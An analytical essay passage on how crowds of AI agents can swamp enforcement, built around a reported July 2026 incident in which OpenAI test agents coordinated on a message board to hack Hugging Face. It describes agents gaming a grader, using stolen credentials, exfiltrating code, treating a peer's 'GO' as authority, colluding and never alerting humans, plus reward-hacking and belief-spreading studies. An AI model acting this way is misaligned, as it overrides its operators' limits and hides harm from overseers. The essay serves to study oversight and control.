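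The agents on the board were a small and unusual group. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, no more than 6 per cent of them used the board. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ajeya Cotra says that the overwhelming majority of the agents active there had impossible tasks.

About 95 per cent of the attackers were instances of one research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release it. The remaining 5 per cent or so were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. These shares partly reflect which agents OpenAI launched, but the research model also seems to have been more likely to attack. OpenAI found that 1,074 instances of the research model and 122 of GPT-5.6 Sol had used the board. If there were 700 attackers, split 95 to 5, then about 62 per cent of the research model's instances on the board attacked,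 compared with about 29 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The comparison is rough because the figures are rounded and some agents had much longer to work than others.

### From one in five to nine in ten

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They kept going because they had read ExploitGym's published paper and expected an automated grader to reject any answer obtained without using the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for this. The agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks, so attacking Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

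| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, late evening | An agent starts the main message board |
| 10 July, 09:40 | An agent posts working Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July, 04:40 | An agent gets private data out of a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 06:00 | The share of agents taking part climbs steeply |
| 11 July, 08:00 to 09:00 | More agents join than in any other hour |
| 11 July, 16:00 | An agent runs its own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
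| 12 July, 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the rest |

About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part before the first success on 11 July, mostly by looking for a way in. The share then rose to more than 90 per cent among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, though some of them took part only briefly. Of all the agents that used the board that week, about 58 per cent joined the attack. At least 167 of the attackers were not among the 533, and many of them had presumably found the board while the attack was under way. Agents that arrived during the attack joined very quickly.

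The jump looks like one of Granovetter's crowds, in which each person who joins brings in the next, but the agents had also all just learned that the attack worked. One agent had demonstrated it, and another had then reproduced the method and posted it for everybody. The first to respond joined when only a fifth of the others were taking part, so the news must have mattered more to them than the size of the crowd. By mid-morning, an agent reading the board would have seen both a working method and hundreds of others using it, and we can't tell from the timing which persuaded it.

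The board also had organisers, unlike the crowd in Leipzig on 9 October. While one agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. That agent played only a small part in the attack itself, which had other coordinators.

### What the agents gave as their reasons

These models write out their reasoning before they act. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag the motives it found, allowing more than one per agent.

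| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these tags carefully, and the reasons a model writes down may not be what caused its behaviour. Still, nearly all the agents showed an interest in the scoring, and they shared the same mistaken belief about it. Scoring was the main motive for only about 60 of them, while roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or the records of other attempts.

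Only 21 agents mentioned helping others as a reason to join, but many did help once they were on the board. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own task so that they could tell the others how the scoring worked. Many of these agents expected the grader to fail them anyway, so they often had less to lose. One with plenty of working time left hesitated until others pressed it to go ahead, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed these experiments backed out of running its own because it judged the risk to its task too high.

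Everyone could see most results through the board, but Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents leaving the work to others the way some students in Hong Kong may have. This may be partly because OpenAI had trained some of its models to work in teams.

The agents generally knew that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent used its peers' behavior as an excuse, as the litterers of Groningen may have used graffiti. But it also gave the impossible task as a reason. We can't tell how common this reasoning was, because "others are doing it" was not one of the tags.

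Permission from another agent could have a similar effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the second agent had no more authority than the first.

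### Refusals and silence

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that saw another uploading malicious data, called this malicious activity and refused to take part at all. OpenAI writes that "some agents" walked away, and quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and another that wrote, "We should not." Neither account gives the total number of such agents. Up to 53 of the 533 agents did not join, but some may have been busy with something else.

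More often, an agent objected to one tactic and carried on with the rest. One kept using stolen credentials but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Another proposed to the board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. A third agent, which had found the first way into Hugging Face's data, vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people, and the second agent dropped it.

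No agent is known to have warned a human. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six agents that considered it. According to the AI model that analysed these cases, some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it but did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead. The silence mattered because one warning that reached the right person could have stopped every agent, whereas in Leipzig the authorities learned nothing from informers that they could not see from the street.

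### How it ended

OpenAI had already accidentally broken up one group of agents. Agents in earlier training runs and tests had been leaving one another messages on a message board since May. On 4 July they overloaded and crashed the service that carried the messages. OpenAI rebuilt the service over the next two days, which wiped the board, and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the following afternoon agents had started a second board. That night an agent unaware of it started a third, which became the main one.

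After the board was wiped, the agents started leaving messages again within about a day, at least twice and independently. If they had left messages only because they saw others doing so, the wipe should have stopped them for longer. The wipe did not change the research model, which OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use. OpenAI found that training had sometimes reinforced unauthorised communication.

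At about 01:30 on 12 July a large fraction of the agents stopped at once. All eleven agents that an AI analyst had ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. Nobody has publicly explained why, and OpenAI's list of key events does not mention it. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process probably shut the agents down, because none of them had discussed a shared deadline.

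The attack continued after it had lost most of its agents. Early on 13 July, those left copied some of Hugging Face's private source code. By then the board held methods and credentials that hundreds of agents had helped to collect, so a few agents could do a lot of harm. Hugging Face locked them out later that day and announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

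OpenAI got its own alert on 19 July, when agents were breaking into its research systems. Some of these agents ran on a different model and had found material that the earlier agents left behind. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, and the next day they connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

### Too much for people to read

Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Wijk and colleagues had far more material to analyze. The board contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and many of the 1,300 records ran to several million tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. If each record had only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than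 30 years to read them all.

The investigators gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The copies made mistakes, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's deceptive request to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that the request was malicious. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. They read selected passages themselves but often had to trust its judgement.

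The records are fairly complete for that week. The investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their collection. But OpenAI had selected most of the records by searching for agents that had used the board, so we can learn little from them about the tens of thousands that had not. Without comparing the two groups, we can't tell how much the board changed the agents' behaviour.

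OpenAI also limited the investigation. It restricted the period to 26 June to 13 July, which left out most of the earlier training and the later break-in at OpenAI. Nearly all the records the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove confidential details and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR took no fee. The investigators admit they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, but they stand by their conclusions.

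### Was this swamping?

Neither account reports an agent that joined because the others made punishment less likely, as swamping would predict, and safety in numbers is not among the seven tagged motives. The penalty the agents wrote about most was failing their task. They expected a grader to read every agent's record, so they perceived a high risk however many of them cheated. In this respect they resembled Americans who leave their wages off a tax return, but the check the agents expected did not exist.

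The agents benefited from their numbers because hundreds of them could divide up the work and share what they found, which let them do things no single agent could have done. Kleiman's commuters gain from a crowd for a different reason, which is that the officer runs out of tickets.

A larger crowd of agents may even have increased the risk of getting caught. The heavy traffic of early July knocked out the message service and brought in OpenAI's security staff. One agent considered keeping a method to itself to "avoid swarm and service patch", apparently because a rush of other agents might lead somebody to fix the flaw.

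A case counts as swamping only if a lone violator would have been punished, and here one probably would not have been. Enforcement was weak before the crowd formed, as it was in occupied Denmark. In late May one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents in an earlier run of the same test, and those on call advised that they did not need to stop it. For the July test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking to measure what the models could do. Its system for monitoring models' reasoning did not cover these tests either.

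OpenAI also had the capacity to stop so many agents. It could shut down the whole test, which takes little more effort for 1,200 agents than for one. But it lacked someone who both understood the early signs and had the authority to act on them.

Correlated violation fits the evidence better. The agents on the board were mostly copies of one model with impossible tasks, and they were looking for ways to cheat before they met. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to break into other systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it gave them the instructions and software that customers use. Changing something that affects every copy can apparently do much more than wiping a message board. But a shared cause doesn't explain everything, because the board gave agents that might have cheated separately a common target and the means to attack it. (The discussion of many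 copies of one model covers why copies behave so alike, and the legal aftermath.)

Swamping is a more realistic danger for whoever has to watch the agents. People can't read millions of words of reasoning as agents produce them, so a human monitor would fall behind as the number of agents grew. OpenAI therefore has AI models do the reading. It says that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though it improved that system with hindsight. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If staff follow this rule when they get more of these alerts than they can investigate, they would stop the agents instead of letting them escape. But false alarms would also stop legitimate work, which will give OpenAI a reason to relax the rule.

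## Many copies of one AI model acting at once

Kleiman thought coordinated violation was rare because people who haven't conspired test a rule one at a time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of one model, and copies can break a rule together without conspiring. That affects how much enforcement capacity a supervisor needs and whether the methods that work on people still apply.

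### A thousand copies and fifty cases

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, each with a 1 per cent chance of breaking a rule each day, and its staff can handle 50 violations a day. If the copies act independently, about 10 violate on a typical day, and the chance of more than 50 is less than one in a billion billion. If all the copies act alike, none violates on 99 days in 100 and all 1,000 violate on the remaining day. The average is still 10 a day, but on the bad day the staff can handle only one violation in 20.

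Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Let *r* be the correlation between any two copies, which is 0 if they act independently and 1 if they always act alike. With *N* copies that each violate with probability *p*, the variance of the number of violations is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

The part of the formula outside the square brackets is the variance for independent copies. The part inside accounts for each copy's correlation with the other 999, so even a small *r* matters. If *r* is 0.1, the variance rises from 9.9 to 999 and the standard deviation from 3.1 to 31.6. As the number of copies grows, the standard deviation shrinks relative to the average if the copies are independent, but with an *r* of 0.1 it never falls below about three times the average.

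How often the staff will be overwhelmed depends on more than the value of *r*. In the second row of the table, all the copies share a risk of violating that follows a beta distribution and is close to zero on most days but high on a few. In the third row, a trigger that occurs one day in 100 makes nearly a third of the copies violate, and the rest act independently.

| How the copies behave | *r* | Days with more than 50 violations | Share of all violations beyond capacity |
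|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | Practically none | Practically none |
| Shared risk that varies from day to day | 0.1 | 6% | 37% |
| Shared trigger for nearly a third of them | 0.1 | 1% | 27% |
| All alike | 1 | 1% | 95% |

A burst like this becomes enforcement swamping only if other copies, or people, notice that the staff are busy and break the rules because of it.

### Why copies act alike

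Copies of a model share the same trained weights, but they can behave differently because their output is partly random. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures both effects in models that made rough estimates of quantities. Two answers from one model to the same question were almost unrelated once their common average was subtracted, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. But the average itself was often wrong, and every answer carried that error. Copies of a model therefore share a bias that depends on the question.

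How correlated the copies' cheating is depends on whether they are in the same situation. Suppose a model always cheats on one of 100 equally common kinds of task and never on the others. If 1,000 copies get tasks at random, about 10 will cheat. If they all get the same task, either all of them will cheat or none will.

Copies working on different tasks can also misbehave because of the same trigger. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that many agents in an AI company read the same code repository, and many others visit the same popular websites. If something there makes one agent misbehave, it may do the same to every agent that reads it. Anderson distinguishes this from misbehaviour that spreads from one agent to another.

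Finally, a copy might reason that the other copies will choose as it does. Suppose 1,000 such copies use Kleiman's parking lot, where one officer can write 100 tickets a day. When everybody else is paying, a human commuter who parks illegally is certain to get a $30 fine. But a copy that expects the others to match its decision compares all of them paying $10 with all of them parking illegally and paying $3 on average. They all park illegally, without exchanging a message. The law-abiding equilibrium is gone, and the city needs the capacity to write 334 tickets a day to restore it. The published accounts of the July attack describe no agent that reasoned about punishment in this way, so for now this is a theoretical risk.

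Different instructions, memories and random sampling weaken the correlation between copies. Conflicting goals can even turn copies against one another, although they share the same weights. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, told Claude agents to convert the same code into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some used self-replicating malware.

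### Does cheating spread between agents?

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

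When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of these, 4 per cent cheated if the record contained only honest work, and 94 per cent did if it showed a cheat that had passed the tests and been accepted. These figures imply that cheating was strongly correlated between members of the same team. The correlation, *r*, would be about 0.17 if one team in 100 had an accepted cheat on its record, and about 0.8 if half of the teams did.

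An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too. A supervisor who punishes a violation but leaves it visible may therefore still lose control as others copy it.

The size of the group made little difference by itself. With an empty record, none of the 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of the 159 in teams of 256 did. This is evidence against a safety-in-numbers effect, though the agents faced no penalty, so being in a larger team could not have lowered their risk of punishment.

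Vaid favours the explanation that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But agents can also learn from a cheat how to pass, which matters when no honest solution would pass. Agents cheated 14 per cent of the time after seeing six honest teammates fail, although they had no cheat to copy.

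Vaid planted one cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Over three rounds the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent. When 64 planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 per cent. The cheating did not carry over to the next problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents cheated again on a new problem 70 per cent of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat, and 32 per cent of the time if they had not. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39 per cent of the time. Restarting an agent may therefore remove most of what it has picked up from others.

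Ideas can spread in the same way. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team of six a belief and an urge to pass it on. Another AI model had rewritten the agent's instructions over many generations to make the belief more infectious. The belief that AI should dominate people spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among copies of GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A love of whales spread more easily. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune.

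Warnings worked less well in Vaid's teams, where 82 per cent of agents still cheated once a cheat had been accepted into the record. This may be because the beliefs distracted agents from their work, while the cheat helped them finish it. The agents at Hugging Face also thought breaking the rules would help with their tasks, so Vaid's result is probably the better guide to a similar incident.

### Will most AI systems be alike?

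Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that the world's AI agents are unlikely to run on many unrelated models, so a single fault could affect many agents at once. He expected most organisations to use an existing model, because training an advanced one costs far more than running a copy. Those that train their own will use a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use their first advanced models to help build later ones, which may inherit the same faults.

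Hubinger concluded that advanced AI systems will probably either all be aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intend, or all be misaligned. Misaligned systems could easily cooperate and might wait until they could act together. People would then get no warning from a smaller failure, so safety would depend on aligning the first advanced system.

Critics questioned whether the systems would be alike in their goals, since companies may use the same algorithms but train their models further on different data for different jobs, which could give them different goals. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, this later training mostly determines which task it does. The critics also noted that humans are built much alike and still fail to cooperate, and that even identical copies can have different goals if each serves a different user. They also expected warnings,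 since early misaligned systems may be too incompetent to hide their faults, and developers may find some in training.

The July attack supports the critics' argument about warnings, because the agents acted well before they could have done irreparable damage, and the attack became public. But Hubinger was mainly concerned with systems that deliberately conceal their aims, and these agents were trying to get information about a test.

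Models from different companies seem to differ in their willingness to break rules. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted, while every OpenAI model cheated more after seeing one. The ranking may depend on the setting. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

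Different language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even if different companies had made them. If that trend continues, the mistakes of different models will become less varied as the models improve.

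Measuring how often two models agree when both are wrong can exaggerate the problem, because it leaves out the questions that only one model gets wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes them. Suppose two models each get 20 questions wrong, including 10 in common, and give the same wrong answer to 6 of those 10. Kim and colleagues' measure puts their agreement at 60 per cent. The broader measure puts it at 20 per cent, because it divides the 6 identical answers by all 30 questions that at least one model got wrong.

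Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. Good recruiters would also all reject some unsuitable applicants, so not all of the gap is error. But when one model wrongly rejects an applicant, the other employers are less likely to correct the mistake than their number suggests.

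### Can anyone punish a copy?

Punishment deters only those who expect to lose something by it. A copy of an AI model may run for an hour, own nothing and have no memory of what happened to earlier copies. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that AI agents can nevertheless respond to incentives, because they pursue goals and change course when an approach makes those goals harder to reach. A sanction could deter an agent by interfering with its goal.

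A sanction deters only if it reaches whoever has the goal. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame for whatever Betty does and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, so the law has to punish both.

Copies of an AI model might each care only about their own task, or they might share a goal. In the first case, stopping a copy that breaks the rules is a real penalty. But if 1,000 copies share a goal and need only one success, stopping 50 of them achieves almost nothing. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of the remaining 950 succeeds is still more than 99.9 per cent.

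Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, run by AI agents but owned by identifiable people. The agents would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so a fine would hurt every agent that shared those resources. The agents in charge would have a reason to keep out others with different goals, and over time each company would act as a single entity that the law could punish. This might work for agents that trade and sign contracts, but it would do less to deter agents like those of July, which used stolen credentials and had no property to lose.

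### One offender or a thousand?

For some purposes it makes more sense to treat all the copies as one. A developer can retrain or halt a model, and either step reaches 1,000 copies as easily as 10. Retraining doesn't depend on the copies fearing it, because it changes what later copies are inclined to do. Because the capacity to prevent further violations grows with the number of violators, it can't be swamped.

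Halting the model stops every copy at once, but cleanup takes longer the more break-ins there are. If 1,000 copies have broken into 1,000 companies, somebody has to find each break-in, replace the stolen passwords and check what the agent changed. A team that can handle 50 cases a day needs 20 days, even if the developer halts the model in the first minute. Detection falls between halting and cleanup, because if copies act alike, a developer who finds one violation knows to look for the rest but still has to find out where they are.

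The volunteers who maintain curl, a free program for transferring data, have already had to deal with many AI-written security reports. Since 2019 the project had paid people who reported security flaws. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless AI output and only about one in 20 had identified a real flaw. Three or four of the seven people on the security team checked each report, each spending half an hour to three hours on it. At two reports a week, the team spent a total of 3 to 24 hours a week on this work.

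The people who sent these reports did not need to conspire. They had access to similar tools, hoped for the same reward, and lost almost nothing if a report was rejected. In January 2026 Stenberg announced the end of the payments, though the volunteers still had to read whatever arrived. The change removed the reward for every sender at once, including honest researchers, some of whom had used AI to find real flaws.

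### Why starting from the front may fail

Dynamic concentration cleared the parking lot because commuters who gave up their spaces remembered why. When a copy of an AI model ends, later copies don't remember what it learned. The developer can put a warning in every copy's instructions, which is cheaper than handing out flyers, but each new copy has to find the threat credible without having seen anyone punished.

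The authority must also be able to tell the violators apart, because a copy that is first on the list can avoid being identified as first if it can restart under another name. The method also takes time, but most of the attackers in July joined within a day.

Shared goals also make enforcement harder. In Lima, somebody would have had to compensate the taxpayers at the top of the list for refusing to pay. Copies that share a goal need no compensation, so the first 50 can use up the whole capacity to punish and leave the other 950 free to act.

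The method may still work on the companies that run the copies, because these companies are few, last for years and have money to lose. A regulator that can investigate only two companies at a time could announce which kind of failure it will pursue first, as Boston did with its gangs.

### When nobody knows who did it

An authority that can't identify the culprit may be unable to punish even one violation. In July, Hugging Face shut out the intruders without knowing whose agents they were. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) studies this problem with cyberattacks by states in mind. In its model, one of several potential attackers gets a chance to strike. The defender sees an unreliable clue about who did it and wants to retaliate only against the guilty party.

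Suppose that A would attack 30 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, and that the defender's evidence doesn't distinguish between them. After an attack, the defender thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that B did it. If she retaliates against anyone who is at least 20 per cent likely to be guilty, B faces retaliation. Now suppose that A becomes more aggressive and would attack 90 per cent of the time. The chance that B is guilty falls to 10 per cent, which is below her threshold, so B can attack without facing retaliation.

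This resembles swamping, since one violator's aggression protects another. But swamping depends on the total number of violations, because an officer has a limited number of tickets, while suspicion here depends on how the attackers compare. If A and B both double their attacks, B is still 25 per cent likely to be guilty and faces the same retaliation as before. For this reason, Baliga and colleagues' model has only one equilibrium and no tipping point.

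They also show that better detection can weaken deterrence. A new monitor might find more attacks but often blame the best-known AI model when it can't identify the source. The defender, knowing that accusations against that model may be wrong, then becomes reluctant to act even on correct ones. Reducing false alarms always helps, and so does detecting more attacks if the monitor can also identify the attacker beyond doubt. A defender who can commit in advance should direct extra retaliation at the attackers who are easiest to identify and most responsive to threats, who may not be the most aggressive.

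A developer can halt its model without knowing which copy committed the violation, but a victim or a court still needs to know whose model it was and who was running it. Many customers may be running the same model.

### Smaller groups, varied models and an off switch

A company could replace its 1,000 copies with 50 copies each of 20 different models. In the worst case, copies of the same model always act alike. If the models still fail independently of one another, the share of violations beyond the staff's capacity falls from 95 to 9 per cent, because one model's failure produces only 50 cases. But at least one model fails on 18 per cent of days instead of 1 per cent, and the company has 20 models to test. In practice, the models' errors would also be correlated, so the benefit would be smaller.

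Variety among models is probably most valuable when the monitor differs from the agents it watches. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. Anderson recommends choosing monitors from a different model family than the agents. Changing the monitor costs far less than replacing the agents.

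Staged release also limits the damage. If the company starts with 50 copies, the staff can handle the violations even if every copy violates. But when the copies act alike, an early period without violations is only weak evidence that they will keep complying. If the trigger for violations occurs on one day in 100, there is a 93 per cent chance that it will not occur in the first week, and running more copies that week would not make it more likely to occur. The company would have to wait 299 days for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

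Halting every copy is most attractive when the copies act alike. If all 1,000 copies break the rules, a general halt stops none that were following them, but if the copies act independently and only 10 break the rules, it also stops 990 that have done nothing wrong. A halt also requires control of the computers running the copies, so a developer that publishes its model's weights can't halt the copies that other people run.

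Identification would help with that. Arbel and colleagues want a digital certificate to tie an agent's legally binding acts to a human owner, similar to the rules that require banks to know who their customers are. But an agent doesn't need a certificate to break into a server, and it could mislead investigators by stealing another agent's certificate. In Baliga and colleagues' model, misidentifying the attacker is worse than failing to detect the attack, so certificates that are easy to forge could do more harm than having none.

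### Suing the developer

Developers and cloud providers, which rent out the computers that agents run on, are natural gatekeepers. A developer can change the model, and a cloud provider can cut off copies even if the developer has lost control of the weights. The developer can more easily meet Kraakman's condition about cheap detection, because it can read everything its own agents write when it tests them. A cloud provider knows much less about what its customers' agents are doing, and it loses money if it disconnects them, as internet providers did when they disconnected file-sharers. It would be reasonable to ask more of the developer and to require the provider mainly to know its customers and act quickly on well-supported requests.

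On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

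*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Four days earlier, four non-profit groups had filed a broader case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. It alleges that AI agents also gained unauthorised access to an Australian health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

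Suing the developer avoids the problem that defeated the record industry, which had to find and sue file-sharers one at a time. A court can hold one defendant responsible for 700 agents, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would apply to every future copy in those tests. The threat of such an order also reaches people who can remember it and have something to lose.

Bonta's case is about a company that ran the agents itself. The case therefore doesn't have to settle what a developer owes the public when a customer runs the copies, or what a cloud provider owes when it only supplies the computers. If those duties remain unclear, a victim may have to trace each customer separately, and enough customers could swamp the courts even if they all used the same model.
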